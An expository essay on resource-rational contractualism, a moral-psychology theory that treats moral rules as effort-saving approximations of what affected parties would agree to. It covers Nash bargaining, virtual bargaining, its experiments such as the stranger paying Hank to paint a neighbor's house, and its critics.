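# Resource-rational contractualism and when people judge it acceptable to break moral rules

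## The problem of exceptions and the ideas needed to discuss it

Resource-rational contractualism (RRC) is a theory in moral psychology about how people decide what is acceptable when their interests conflict. According to the theory, much moral judgment approximates what the affected parties would agree to if they could negotiate. People make this approximation using methods that trade accuracy against effort, and following a familiar moral rule is one of the methods that take little effort. Levine, Chater and colleagues set out the theory in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), a paper for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Twenty-seven commentaries appeared in June 2026, along with a reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026).

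The theory is supposed to explain, among other things, why people accept some exceptions to a rule and refuse others. A customer who waited in line at a coffee shop and received the wrong coffee can usually go back to the front to have it replaced, but a customer who is in a big hurry can't skip the line. The familiar rule, "wait your turn", doesn't mention either case. Most people would still judge both quickly, so they must be using something besides the rule.

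It is hard to explain people's judgments about exceptions by supposing that they know a longer rule with the exceptions written in. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, point out that someone with a bloody nose may go into a café and take a napkin, though this is strictly speaking stealing, but may not take the whole stack to restock at home. A rule with an exception for nosebleeds would therefore also need a limit on quantity, and probably further amendments. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, start from the premise that nobody can write rules in advance for every situation.

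It is also hard to explain these judgments by saying that people add up harms and benefits. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) observe that a deli customer can usually skip the line for a glass of tap water but not for a soda, even if both requests delay everyone equally. The coffee shop raises the same difficulty, since the hurried customer might gain as much from skipping ahead as the customer with the wrong order. Levine and colleagues trace the difference to what the line is for.

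### Rules, consequences and agreement

Philosophers sort most theories of right action into three families, and psychologists use the same three to describe how people think. An example from Awad and colleagues illustrates all three. An office worker has run out of coffee, and the question is whether he may take a spoonful of the grounds that an absent colleague keeps in her desk.

Deontological theories judge an act by whether it conforms to moral rules, rights and duties, and they hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. The relevant fact here is that the coffee grounds belong to someone else, so taking them is stealing. Consequentialist theories judge an act by the state of affairs it brings about. Utilitarianism, the best-known of them, counts everyone's welfare impartially and favors the largest total, so it compares the good the coffee would do the worker with the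 harm its loss would do the colleague. Contractualist theories derive permission from agreement. The worker may take the grounds if the colleague would agree to it, perhaps because she expects to run out one day and want the same favor.

Psychologists have studied the first two kinds of thinking at length. People's judgments of a harm depend on whether someone caused it by acting or by failing to act, and whether it was intended, which suggests that they attend to types of action. Many people will also sacrifice one life to save five in thought experiments about runaway trolleys, which suggests that they count outcomes. Psychologists have studied agreement much less. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg included it in their accounts of how children's moral understanding develops, but Levine and colleagues describe the later literature as sparse.

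### Two meanings of a moral contract

Philosophers who ground morality in agreement disagree about who is agreeing, and why. Contractarianism descends from Thomas Hobbes. Its parties look after their own interests, and they accept moral limits because each of them does better when everyone accepts them. David Gauthier developed the most influential modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he began from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so that both cheat and both end up worse off than if neither had. People who dispose themselves to act morally toward others with the same disposition can escape the trap. Which moral rules they would settle on is then a matter for bargaining. Gauthier's answer was the outcome that keeps the largest relative concession,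 measured from each party's ideal, as small as possible. (In 2013 he changed his mind and denied that the problem was a bargaining problem at all.)

Contractualism in the narrow sense is T. M. Scanlon's view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. A person burdened by a principle has an objection to it, but she can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily. Scanlon compares objections one person against another, so many small ones can't add up to outweigh one large one. The objections also don't have to be about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* notes that a person could reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a random draw would have imposed exactly the same burden on someone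 else, because the racial principle fails to respect her.

The motives differ as well. A contractarian wants to justify himself to other people because that gets them to cooperate, while Scanlon's contractualist wants to be able to do so for its own sake and treats others as her moral equals from the outset. John Rawls, whom philosophers usually place with Scanlon on the Kantian side, built equality into the contract differently, by having the parties choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they will occupy.

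Levine and colleagues use "contractualism" for all of these views. They acknowledge the distinction in a note and say they mean the general class of theories on which permissibility comes from some form of agreement. This usage is established, and psychologists have some reason to use a broad term before they know which kind of agreement people have in mind. The drawback is that it combines different traditions. RRC's formal tools come from bargaining theory, which belongs to the contractarian side, while its listed philosophical ancestors include Kant, Rawls and Scanlon. In one of the 2026 commentaries, *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object to the merger on these grounds. They argue that standards of fairness shape how people reason while bargaining, and that strategic self-interest can't account for people's judgments when one party is in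 a much stronger position than the other.

### Mutual benefit and the Nash bargaining solution

An arrangement is mutually beneficial when it leaves every party better off than that party would be without it. The baseline for this comparison is what each party gets if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the no-agreement position or the party's outside option. Usually many arrangements are better for everyone than this baseline, and the parties still have to choose one.

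In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among possible agreements. He treated bargaining as a two-person game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and worked from a few general assumptions. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. If an agreement gives two people utilities u₁ and u₂, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, this product is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

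Levine and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which two people, here called Ana and Ben, must agree on how to divide ten tokens or get nothing. Each token is worth one dollar to Ana and two dollars to Ben, and the stakes are small enough to treat dollars as utility.

| Tokens to Ana | Tokens to Ben | Ana's gain (dollars) | Ben's gain (dollars) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
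| 3 | 7 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Giving Ben everything produces the largest sum, 20, but Ana has no reason to sign that agreement. Its product is zero, as it is whenever either person gains nothing. The Nash solution is five tokens each, for gains of 5 and 10 dollars, which has the highest product, 50, although the sum falls to 15. Moving one more token from Ana to Ben would lower her gain by a fifth, from 5 to 4, and raise his by a fifth, from 10 to 12, but the product would fall to 48. Ben's valuing tokens twice as highly doesn't change the solution, because it doubles every product in the table, so the same division still has the highest one.

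The no-deal outcome does affect the split. Suppose Ben can collect 8 dollars elsewhere if the talks break down, while Ana still gets nothing. His gain is now whatever he receives above 8 dollars, and the product of their gains is largest when Ana gets three tokens and Ben gets seven. She gains 3 dollars and he gains 6. Ben has more bargaining power because he loses less if the talks fail, just as workers get better offers when they can easily find other jobs. Whether Ana has a legitimate complaint about getting three tokens is a separate and contested question.

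Levine and colleagues add that the Nash solution gives more of a good to a person who needs more of it to get the same gain, such as a large person who needs more food. This isn't true in general. In their own token example, Ana needs twice as many tokens as Ben to get the same number of dollars, and she still gets five. The claim does hold when people can have enough of the good. If there are ten portions of food, and a small eater is full after three and a large eater after seven, the solution is to feed both fully.

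Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's assumptions with a different set of four and derived a solution that gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. For the ten tokens, both solutions give each person five, which is half of either person's maximum. The solutions differ if Ben has no use for more than five tokens. Nash's still gives each person five, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ben three and a third, because the most he could gain has halved.

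Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints suggests another division. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a formal treatment of moral theories, models contractualism as maximizing the welfare of whoever does worst. In the token case, this gives Ana six and two-thirds tokens and Ben three and a third, so that each gets about 6.67 dollars. This is a crude rendering of Scanlon, whose reasons for rejecting a principle go beyond welfare. But the same ten tokens can be split 5–5 or roughly 7–3 depending on which notion of agreement a theorist picks, and both splits count as "contractualist" in the broad sense.

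RRC doesn't depend on Nash's particular formula. Levine and colleagues use it as an illustration, and they grant that real bargaining takes time, often involves more than two parties, and depends on factors such as reputation and precedent that the simple model leaves out. They do keep two of its conditions, that either party can walk away freely before they agree and that neither can back out alone afterwards.

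### Resource rationality

Working out what everyone would agree to is hard, and asking them is often impossible. "Resource-rational" in the theory's name refers to the general idea that the best method for a person with limited time, information and processing power is the one that best balances results against effort. That method may well produce errors sometimes.

A commuter with a choice of two routes could check the traffic every morning, which takes a minute. The usual route is faster on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, the other would save five minutes. Checking takes a minute a day but saves only half a minute on average, so the commuter does better to take the usual route without looking, even though it is the slower route one day in ten. On the morning of a flight, checking is worth the minute, because a five-minute delay might mean missing the plane.

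Moral rules could work in the same way. Kwon and colleagues list several reasons for having them, such as making coordination easier and guarding against the temptation to treat oneself as an exception. They emphasize efficiency, because a rule gives a fairly good answer most of the time with very little thought. Many psychologists had already described moral rules as shortcuts that save thought, usually assuming that the rules approximate what would produce the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues also treat rules as shortcuts, but propose that they approximate mutually beneficial agreement.

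In the token example, "split it evenly" takes very little effort to apply, because two people can use it without knowing what a token is worth to either of them. The rule matches the Nash solution exactly, though it is a poor approximation to the largest sum, reaching 15 out of a possible 20. It no longer matches the Nash solution once Ben has his eight dollars waiting elsewhere, because an even split then yields a product of 10 when the best available is 18. A rule of this kind works well in ordinary cases and poorly in unusual ones, and according to RRC the unusual cases are where people should be readiest to reconsider it.

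### What makes an act right, how to decide, and what people think

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of working out what to do. The commuter's criterion for a good choice is arriving soonest, and the procedure is habit. A utilitarian can also believe that total welfare is what makes acts right and still keep promises by rule, because they think calculating the welfare effects of each promise would take too long and go wrong too often.

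In RRC, agreement is the criterion and rules are among the procedures. An exception is a case in which the usual procedure gives an answer that the parties wouldn't have agreed to. Agreement can also be a procedure, as when someone deliberately imagines asking the other person for permission. The experiments on RRC are hard to interpret without separating these two roles. People's verdicts could match what the parties would have agreed to without anyone imagining a negotiation, because a well-chosen rule could produce the same verdicts. One of the 2026 commentaries is titled "Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process", a position that is coherent only if the roles are distinct. *Bounded Morality* differs from RRC by treating contractualism itself as a strategy for agents with limited computing power, in which they consider few people but trace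 the consequences for them far into the future.

A descriptive theory of morality is about what people think is right or wrong, while a normative theory is about what actually is. Awad and colleagues explicitly present their work as descriptive, and the 2024 statement of RRC is also descriptive, although Hobbes, Gauthier and Scanlon were all doing normative philosophy. The "ideal" of agreement in RRC is therefore the target that human judgment tends toward, and someone could accept that claim while thinking that human judgment is often mistaken.

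A worker might accept a miserable wage because the alternative is worse, and bargaining theory predicts such deals. If most people condemn the deal, that is evidence against resource-rational contractualism as a description of their judgment, whether or not they are right. The same deal also counts against agreement as a moral standard if it really is wrong, even if nobody minds.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) defend the normative claim in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which recommends RRC as a guide for how AI systems ought to make decisions that affect people with conflicting values. Experiments on human judgment could not by themselves establish that AI systems ought to follow RRC. They argue for it on the grounds that principles all parties can endorse after a fair process avoid imposing one party's values on another.

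## Moral rules as stored agreements: the theory and its parts

The most accurate way to find out what people would agree to is to have everyone affected by a choice negotiate over that choice alone. Levine and colleagues treat this as the ideal, but most of their theory is about substitutes that take less effort. People can save effort on the process by imagining a negotiation or reusing the result of an old one. They can also save effort on the terms by settling many cases at once, either with a welfare standard, which is an accepted weighting of one person's welfare against another's, or with an action standard, which is a rule or norm about a type of action.

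Three kinds of process and three kinds of terms make nine methods of moral judgment.

| Terms | Real bargaining | Imagined bargaining | Reuse of past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Splitting tonight's cab fare | Taking an absent colleague's granola bar (virtual bargaining) | Coming late to class a second time (precedent) |
| Welfare standard | Getting angry at a boss who ignores a birthday | Foreseeing that anger (implied valuation) | Cutting a cake so that each child's wishes count equally |
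| Action standard | Fishermen making rules for shared waters | Asking "what if everybody littered?" (universalization) | Following one pool's rules at another pool |

Friends who share a cab can agree on how to settle the fare, and their agreement covers only that ride. A hungry worker who knows that an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk can't ask her for one, so he imagines what she would say. Relying on precedent takes even less effort. Suppose a student comes to class five minutes late on the first day and the professor says nothing, but on the second day the student is late again and gets no credit for participation. The student may feel wronged, because the first day seemed to settle how they would treat lateness. The student didn't need to negotiate or imagine negotiating, only to notice that the two days were alike. Levine and colleagues leave that judgment of likeness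 to intuition, so the theory doesn't yet predict when a professor could fairly answer that overlooking one late arrival doesn't mean agreeing to overlook lateness all term.

People occasionally bargain over welfare standards openly, as when public health agencies work out how to distribute scarce resources. More often they do it through emotions. An employee whose boss celebrated a colleague's birthday but ignored his is probably angry about more than the missed party. Levine and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on anger, interpret his anger as a bid for the boss to value him more, and her remorse as a sign that she is adjusting. A boss who foresees this can bargain in her head by considering how little she would seem to value the employee if she ignored his birthday, and whether he would accept that. This is implied valuation. In virtual bargaining, she would instead consider whether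 he would agree to go without a party.

There is some evidence that people think this way. In experiments where people divide resources with a partner, they attend to how the partner perceives the division, even when the partner is mistaken, so they must be tracking what the partner thinks as well as the payoffs. But these experiments predate RRC, and they don't show that people then imagine a negotiation over the weights.

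People skip that negotiation when they reuse a welfare standard. Suppose a family already divides desserts equally, and one child wants lots of frosting, another wants a corner piece and the third wants the piece with the frosting rose. The parents only have to look for the cuts that satisfy all three equally.

People can use the same three processes to settle on action standards. Fishermen who depend on the same waters often negotiate rules for using them. Someone tempted to litter can ask which pattern of behavior the community would want everyone to adopt. A swimmer at an unfamiliar pool can follow the rules she knows from another one, without thinking about negotiations or consequences. Levine and colleagues regard this last method as the one that uses the fewest resources.

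### "Model-based" and "model-free"

Levine and colleagues call imagined bargaining "model-based" and the reuse of earlier results "model-free". They borrow the terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines use rewards to learn which actions to take. A model-based learner works out what to do from a model of how the world works, like a driver planning a new route on a map. A model-free learner relies on stored results. After touching a hot stove, for example, someone may avoid stoves without working out again what would happen.

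In RRC, the model in "model-based" is a model of bargaining. The parents with the cake count as model-free because they don't imagine the children negotiating, although they still need to predict how much each child will like each piece. Le Pargneux (2025), in the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, lists weighted cost-benefit calculation among the model-based methods, while Levine and colleagues classify it as model-free once the weights are settled. Both classifications make sense, but they show that the table's columns don't simply rank methods by effort. Reusing an agreement takes less thought than imagining one when the terms are the same, but not necessarily otherwise. Cutting a cake to suit three children could easily take more thought than imagining whether a colleague would mind losing a granola bar.

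### When a weighting is good enough

Once people have a welfare standard, they pick whatever produces the most welfare after weighting. This can be a poor substitute for bargaining. In the earlier example, each of the ten tokens is worth one dollar to Ana and two to Ben. If Ana's dollars count less than twice as much as Ben's, giving Ben every token produces the largest weighted total. If they count more than twice as much, giving Ana every token does. No weighting singles out the even split, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

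Weighing each other's welfare works better over a long series of choices than in a single one. Suppose two friends often need favors that take 1 unit of welfare from the helper and give the other person 3. Each favor alone benefits only the recipient. But if the friends weight each other's welfare equally, every favor is worth doing, and after one in each direction both are 2 units ahead. Levine and colleagues therefore expect people to use welfare standards in lasting relationships, where the occasions vary too much for a rule. Their example is whether to pick up a friend's dry cleaning across town, despite an urgent deadline, while the friend is on the phone dealing with a sister's arrest.

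The weights also change with the setting. A kindergarten teacher at work thinks mostly about his pupils and little about his elderly parents, and over the holidays he does the reverse. In many cultures people split a windfall evenly with an anonymous stranger, though they don't give strangers' welfare equal weight in the rest of their lives. Levine and colleagues explain both patterns by proposing that agreements are limited in scope. The teacher agreed to care for the class during working hours, and the norm of splitting evenly applies to windfalls. They also expect people to give more weight to those who have more to offer them, or who have other relationships to turn to, because such people have more bargaining power.

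### Making, storing and teaching a rule

People can arrive at an action standard by negotiating it, by imagining what they would negotiate, or by generalizing from precedents. Levine and colleagues cite decades of fieldwork showing that communities that share fisheries and similar resources generally did best when the people affected worked out and enforced their own rules instead of having outsiders impose them. Once a rule is in place, nobody has to repeat the bargaining. Children learn the rules from instruction or by watching adults, so most people who follow a rule had no part in making it. For them, the rule approximates an agreement only as long as their circumstances resemble those of the people who negotiated it.

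A rule has to balance accuracy against generality, and Levine and colleagues give an example of each kind of failure. A rule against stealing money from the woman in a floral dress at a café on a particular corner on May 7 is never wrong, but it is too specific to be used again. "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere and is wrong whenever somebody ought to act.

They describe the balance in words, but simple arithmetic captures it. Suppose it costs c to negotiate a case from scratch and k to make and learn a rule, and the rule goes wrong in a fraction p of cases, with an average loss of L. If applying the rule takes no effort and fresh negotiation always gets the right answer, then over n cases the rule saves

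n × (c − pL) − k.

Two parents could spend five minutes every Wednesday discussing who will drive the children to gymnastics. Instead, they spend twenty minutes agreeing that one of them will do it all fall. Over twelve weeks, the discussions would have taken sixty minutes. The rule takes thirty-five, including fifteen minutes wasted the one time it turns out badly. For the floral-dress rule, n is 1, so there is nothing to gain from making it. For "Don't do anything!", n is enormous, but pL is larger than c, so every further use adds to the loss.

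Rules have advantages besides saving thought. Some problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, have several equally good answers, and a rule picks one that everyone can expect others to follow. It is also much easier to see whether a neighbor has parked on the street after 8 p.m. than how much he cares about the other residents. When compliance is easy to observe, people can more easily know whom to trust or blame, and be confident that others will reach the same verdict. Rules would have these benefits whatever their purpose, so the benefits explain why people have rules but don't favor RRC over other accounts.

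### Do rules approximate agreement or total welfare?

The older view is that moral rules are shortcuts for achieving the greatest total welfare. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that even utilitarians should mostly follow familiar moral rules in daily life, which he called thinking at the "intuitive level". Levine and colleagues attribute versions of this view to the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Greene's dual-process theory distinguishes quick, emotional judgments based on prohibitions from slower ones based on consequences.

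In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) argued that people learn rules that produce good consequences in a limited range of cases, and then apply them in cases where they don't. In one of his experiments with Ilana Ritov, participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. Most participants would vaccinate their own child only if the death rate among vaccinated children was well below 9 in 10,000. The reluctant participants tolerated about 5 in 10,000 on average, half the risk of the disease. Baron's explanation is that harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, and people go on treating acts as worse when that difference is absent.

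This is good evidence that people stretch rules too far, but it doesn't show what the rules are supposed to approximate. A child facing these risks would presumably agree to the vaccine, so RRC would also count the refusal as a mistake. Baron's own argument against the reluctance is that the child has reason to endorse a norm of vaccinating her. He reports that participants largely dropped their bias when they heard an argument of this kind.

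The two views give different answers only when one person's gain is another's loss. Levine and colleagues discuss a rich baker who doesn't much want his bread and a poor customer who would benefit greatly from it. Giving the bread away would produce the most welfare, but the two would probably agree that the customer should pay something. More generally, respect for property often stops people from moving goods to those who need them more. Levine and colleagues explain this pattern with formal models in which self-interested agents come to defend what they have and defer to others' similar claims. They make a similar argument about promises. If only total welfare mattered, people could break a promise whenever someone else would gain more than the promisee would lose. Most people think a promise binds unless both parties agree to drop it, or would agree if they could be asked.

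These arguments work against a person who calculates total welfare case by case, but they are much less effective against utilitarians who rely on rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) distinguishes two such positions. Full rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it. Others, including Hare, use rules only as a decision procedure. Both would tell people to respect property and keep promises.

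Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons not to decide every act by calculating its consequences. People often don't know what their options will lead to, finding out can take more effort than it is worth, and they underestimate the harm to others from acts that benefit themselves. They also know this about one another. If people stole or broke their word whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, others would have to spend heavily on protecting their property and would hesitate to start any cooperation that takes time to produce benefits. Philosophers dispute how far trust would collapse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who argued that it wouldn't. But Hooker thinks each of the other problems is enough to rule out constant calculation.

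Rule-based utilitarianism explains why property and promising exist, and why people treat them so strictly, about as well as RRC does. It can also explain why the promisee may release the promiser, since the promisee usually knows best whether keeping the promise still matters. The kindergarten teacher case doesn't decide between the theories either, because rules that give people special responsibility for those near them may well produce the most good overall. Lloyd's commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* (2026), objects that Levine and colleagues overstate what rival theories fail to explain. Another commentary, *What is morality for?* (2026), argues that other moral theories can be combined with resource rationality in the same way.

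A better test between RRC and a rule-based welfare view would compare the rules each implies. Someone with ten coats would probably lose less by giving one up than a person with none would gain, so welfare-maximizing rules favor some redistribution, limited by the need to reward productive work. Rules that reflected a bargain between owners and non-owners would presumably leave more with the owners, who lose little if there is no deal. The two views might also differ on exceptions. Suppose breaking a promise would help a third person far more than it would hurt the promisee, but the promisee would never consent. A rule-utilitarian with a rule about preventing disasters would allow it if enough was at stake. RRC's answer depends on whether the third person is part of the imagined negotiation, which the theory doesn't specify. Levine and colleagues support their claims about property and promising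 with formal models and intuitions, but neither distinguishes the two views.

### The debt to Parfit

The subtitle of the 2024 paper calls RRC a "triple theory", a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of deontology, consequentialism and contractualism lead to the same principles, and he compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain. In Le Pargneux's account, Parfit first argued that the principles no one could reasonably reject (Scanlon's test) are also the ones everyone could rationally will to be universal laws (a Kantian test). He then argued that these principles are the "optimific" ones, meaning those whose universal acceptance would make things go best. On Parfit's theory, an act is wrong if principles that pass all three tests forbid it.

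Levine and colleagues take from Parfit the idea that standards about actions or welfare can be based on agreement. Unlike his, their theory is about how people think, and they don't claim that it covers all of morality. It also allows for more conflict than Parfit's theory, in which three tests select the same principles. In RRC, a rule or a weighting is an approximation that can miss what the parties would have agreed to.

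In Parfit's contractualism, the parties agree on the principles with the best consequences. If the agreements people imagine led to the same principles, RRC and the utilitarian welfare view would recommend the same rules, and no experiment on the content of rules could distinguish them. RRC avoids this because its parties bargain from their actual positions, so those with better alternatives get more. RRC therefore depends on the feature of bargaining that Kantian contractualists reject.

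### How minds and institutions store agreements

If moral rules are stored agreements, the mind must represent those agreements in some form. In a 2026 commentary, Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner suggest that people represent them as something like computer programs, built by recombining clauses from earlier agreements, in what they call a "legalese-of-thought". Ordinary programs would be too rigid, though. People have lost millions of dollars through "smart contracts", which are legal agreements written as executable code, when something happened that the programmers hadn't foreseen. Human contracts often leave terms vague on purpose, as when the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches without defining the word.

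Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner therefore propose probabilistic programs, which combine explicit rules with degrees of confidence. A clause might permit borrowing something if the borrower is confident enough that the owner would want them to have it. They present no experiments, but their proposal would give RRC a way to measure how complicated a rule is. RRC needs such a measure to calculate whether a rule is worth making, but doesn't supply one. With an explicit format for rules, a researcher could predict when people stop adding special cases to a list and switch to a general rule.

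Societies also store agreements in institutions, not just in individual minds. *Institutions as cached computation for resource-rational negotiation* (2026) criticizes Levine and colleagues for overlooking this. On this account, institutions are agreements computed in advance, which spare people from negotiating repeatedly. They can also become rigid, which creates new occasions to negotiate. For example, a town might keep reserving its streets for residents' cars long after a new garage has made the rule pointless. A driver can see this immediately but can't change the rule without the council. An outdated institution is therefore likely to last longer than an outdated personal habit, and people may keep obeying rules they would no longer agree to.

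In 2024, Levine and colleagues expected the logic of agreement to help explain institutions such as legislatures and courts, but left open how much of the explanation would come from individual psychology. They compared the question to economics, where individual decision-making explains much more about shoppers than about the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, they use the commentaries to revise the theory, and group their replies into extensions, challenges and wider applications.

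### What the theory leaves out

RRC covers only choices in which people's interests affect one another. Levine and colleagues accept that it doesn't explain why people condemn acts without a victim, such as consensual incest or eating certain foods. It also doesn't explain why people admire courage or prudence in someone whose conduct affects nobody else.

Resource-rational contractualism (RRC) also excludes some duties to other people. Parents feel bound to provide for their children, even though an infant has no bargaining power. Its proponents think natural selection explains this better than anything resembling negotiation. Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues have a more ambitious evolutionary theory that tries to cover duties to kin and supposedly harmless wrongs. They can attempt this because, in their theory, evolution shapes the moral sense to find mutually beneficial arrangements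 without anyone having to reason about an agreement. RRC is limited to what individuals work out by learning and thinking.

RRC keeps two conditions from simple bargaining models, that people can walk away before agreeing and that the deal binds them afterwards. These conditions also limit the theory, which leaves open what happens under coercion or when nobody can enforce a deal. It also doesn't specify who takes part. Parents deciding who will pick up the children may or may not need to consider what the children want, and a country setting its carbon emissions may or may not owe other countries a say.

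Obligations to distant strangers are harder to classify. Levine and colleagues suggest that some of them come from stretching a standard beyond the cases it was made for, as when a shopkeeper treats an out-of-town visitor with the courtesy he owes to regulars. Generosity may also improve a person's reputation with people who can return it. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory would be hard to refute if its defenders could call any unexplained kindness an overextended agreement. They need to predict when people will overextend agreements. Lloyd thinks Levine and colleagues understate how many judgments their theory can't easily explain, such as those about future generations and nonhuman animals.

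## Imagining what the affected person would agree to

Surgeons normally need a patient's consent before they operate. If a patient arrives unconscious with a ruptured spleen, nearly everyone thinks the surgeon may go ahead, because the patient would agree if she could speak. The surgeon must not also straighten her nose, since she might not want that and it can wait until she wakes. If she carries a card refusing blood transfusions, the surgeon has to consider what she would say, even though most patients would accept the blood.

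This method is called virtual bargaining, and the hungry worker used it for his colleague's granola bar. It involves working out whom the decision affects, what each of them wants, what each would get without a deal, and what they would settle on. In the hospital, the decision mainly affects the patient, who presumably wants to live and will die without surgery. The surgeon wants the same thing, so settling on terms is trivial. Simply asking "Would she say yes?" would lead to the same verdict. Imagining a negotiation helps only when people's interests conflict and they have to agree on terms, so the main experiments involve money.

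### Origins in coordination games

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, developed the idea to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Game theorists usually analyze such situations by looking for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. (Nash's bargaining solution is a separate idea.) Many games have several equilibria, and the definition alone doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

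Suppose two people get paid only if they independently pick the same option. One option pays 10 units to the first person and 1 to the second, and the other pays 5 to each. Both picking the same option is an equilibrium in either case, and the uneven option has the larger total. Misyak and Chater expect people to pick the even option, because both players know that the second person would never agree to the uneven one. The even option also has the larger product of gains, 25 compared with 10.

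Virtual bargaining can also lead to outcomes that aren't equilibria. Misyak and Chater show this with a modified prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 30 each if both cooperate and 20 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 40. Players can also cooperate and set a booby trap, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and has no other effect unless the other player defects, when it leaves the defector with −100. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, because a player always gets 1 more by cooperating without a trap than with one, and when neither player sets a trap, each does better by defecting.

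Two people who could talk, however, would agree to set traps and get 29 each. Either could still save a unit by not setting a trap, but this wouldn't hurt the other. Misyak and Chater require only that neither party can exploit the other, so the agreement qualifies. (The players could do slightly better by each setting a trap just over one time in fourteen, which is often enough to make defection unprofitable.) When people played the game, their choices fit virtual bargaining well and didn't match the standard equilibrium prediction.

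Getting from coordination to morality takes a further step. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a gangster and his fearful sidekick. If the gangster hands the sidekick a stolen watch, the sidekick assumes he is only supposed to look at it and gives it back, but if the sidekick hands one over, the gangster keeps it. Virtual bargaining explains how they understand each other, but hardly anyone would conclude that the gangster deserves the watch. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises the more basic problem that a bargain nobody has struck doesn't seem to give anybody a reason to act on it. It cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

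In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) apply virtual bargaining to moral judgment. Their claim is descriptive, so it can avoid Dworkin's problem. They propose that people can imagine agreements, and that their participants' culture accepts this as a way to decide when someone may break a rule. For that to be true, people only have to treat hypothetical consent as if it counted, as they do with the unconscious patient.

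### The stranger's offer

*The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) introduced the case that most of this research uses. A wealthy stranger offers a man named Hank $1 million to paint his next-door neighbor's house blue. The neighbor is on vacation and can't be reached for a week, but the stranger wants an answer today. The case is deliberately strange so that people can't rely on a verdict they already have.

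Suppose the stranger offers M dollars, d is the least the neighbor would accept for putting up with the paint, and Hank pays the neighbor t. If money stands for utility and both gain nothing without a deal, Hank gains M − t and the neighbor gains t − d. The Nash bargaining solution is the payment that maximizes

(M − t) × (t − d).

Each extra dollar for the neighbor comes out of Hank's share, so the product is largest when their gains are equal, which gives

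t = (M + d) / 2.

If the stranger offers Hank $1,000,000 and the neighbor would accept as little as $10,000, Hank should pay the neighbor $505,000, which leaves each of them $495,000 better off. If the neighbor would need more than the stranger is offering (d > M), no payment leaves both of them better off, and Hank should turn the stranger away.

Other methods give different answers. The neighbor's minimum is $10,000, so if Hank could make him a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Hank could keep almost $990,000. Someone who applies a flat rule against altering other people's property will refuse any sum. Someone who adds up welfare will accept, because a gain of $1,000,000 outweighs a loss of $10,000. But the simplest version of this calculation doesn't settle who should get the money. A more thorough welfare-maximizer would probably give it to charity.

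In the 2018 study's first experiment, 151 people recruited online chose the most morally acceptable of four responses. Hank could refuse, keep all the money, donate it, or share it with the neighbor. The 48 participants who read the original story favored sharing. Many thought Hank should give the neighbor half, and many others said $5,000, which is roughly what it might take to repaint the house.

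The other participants read one of two comparison stories. In one, the stranger wanted Hank to paint his own house, and the 53 people who read it tended to say that Hank could keep the money. In the other, someone painted the neighbor's house by mistake, and a stranger happened to give Hank $1 million unconditionally. About as many people as in the original story wanted Hank to give the neighbor something, but most of them meant a small sum for repainting, and almost nobody suggested an even split. The harm to the neighbor and Hank's windfall are the same as in the original story, but Hank didn't do the painting and doesn't need the neighbor's agreement to get the money, so on the bargaining account the neighbor has no claim to half.

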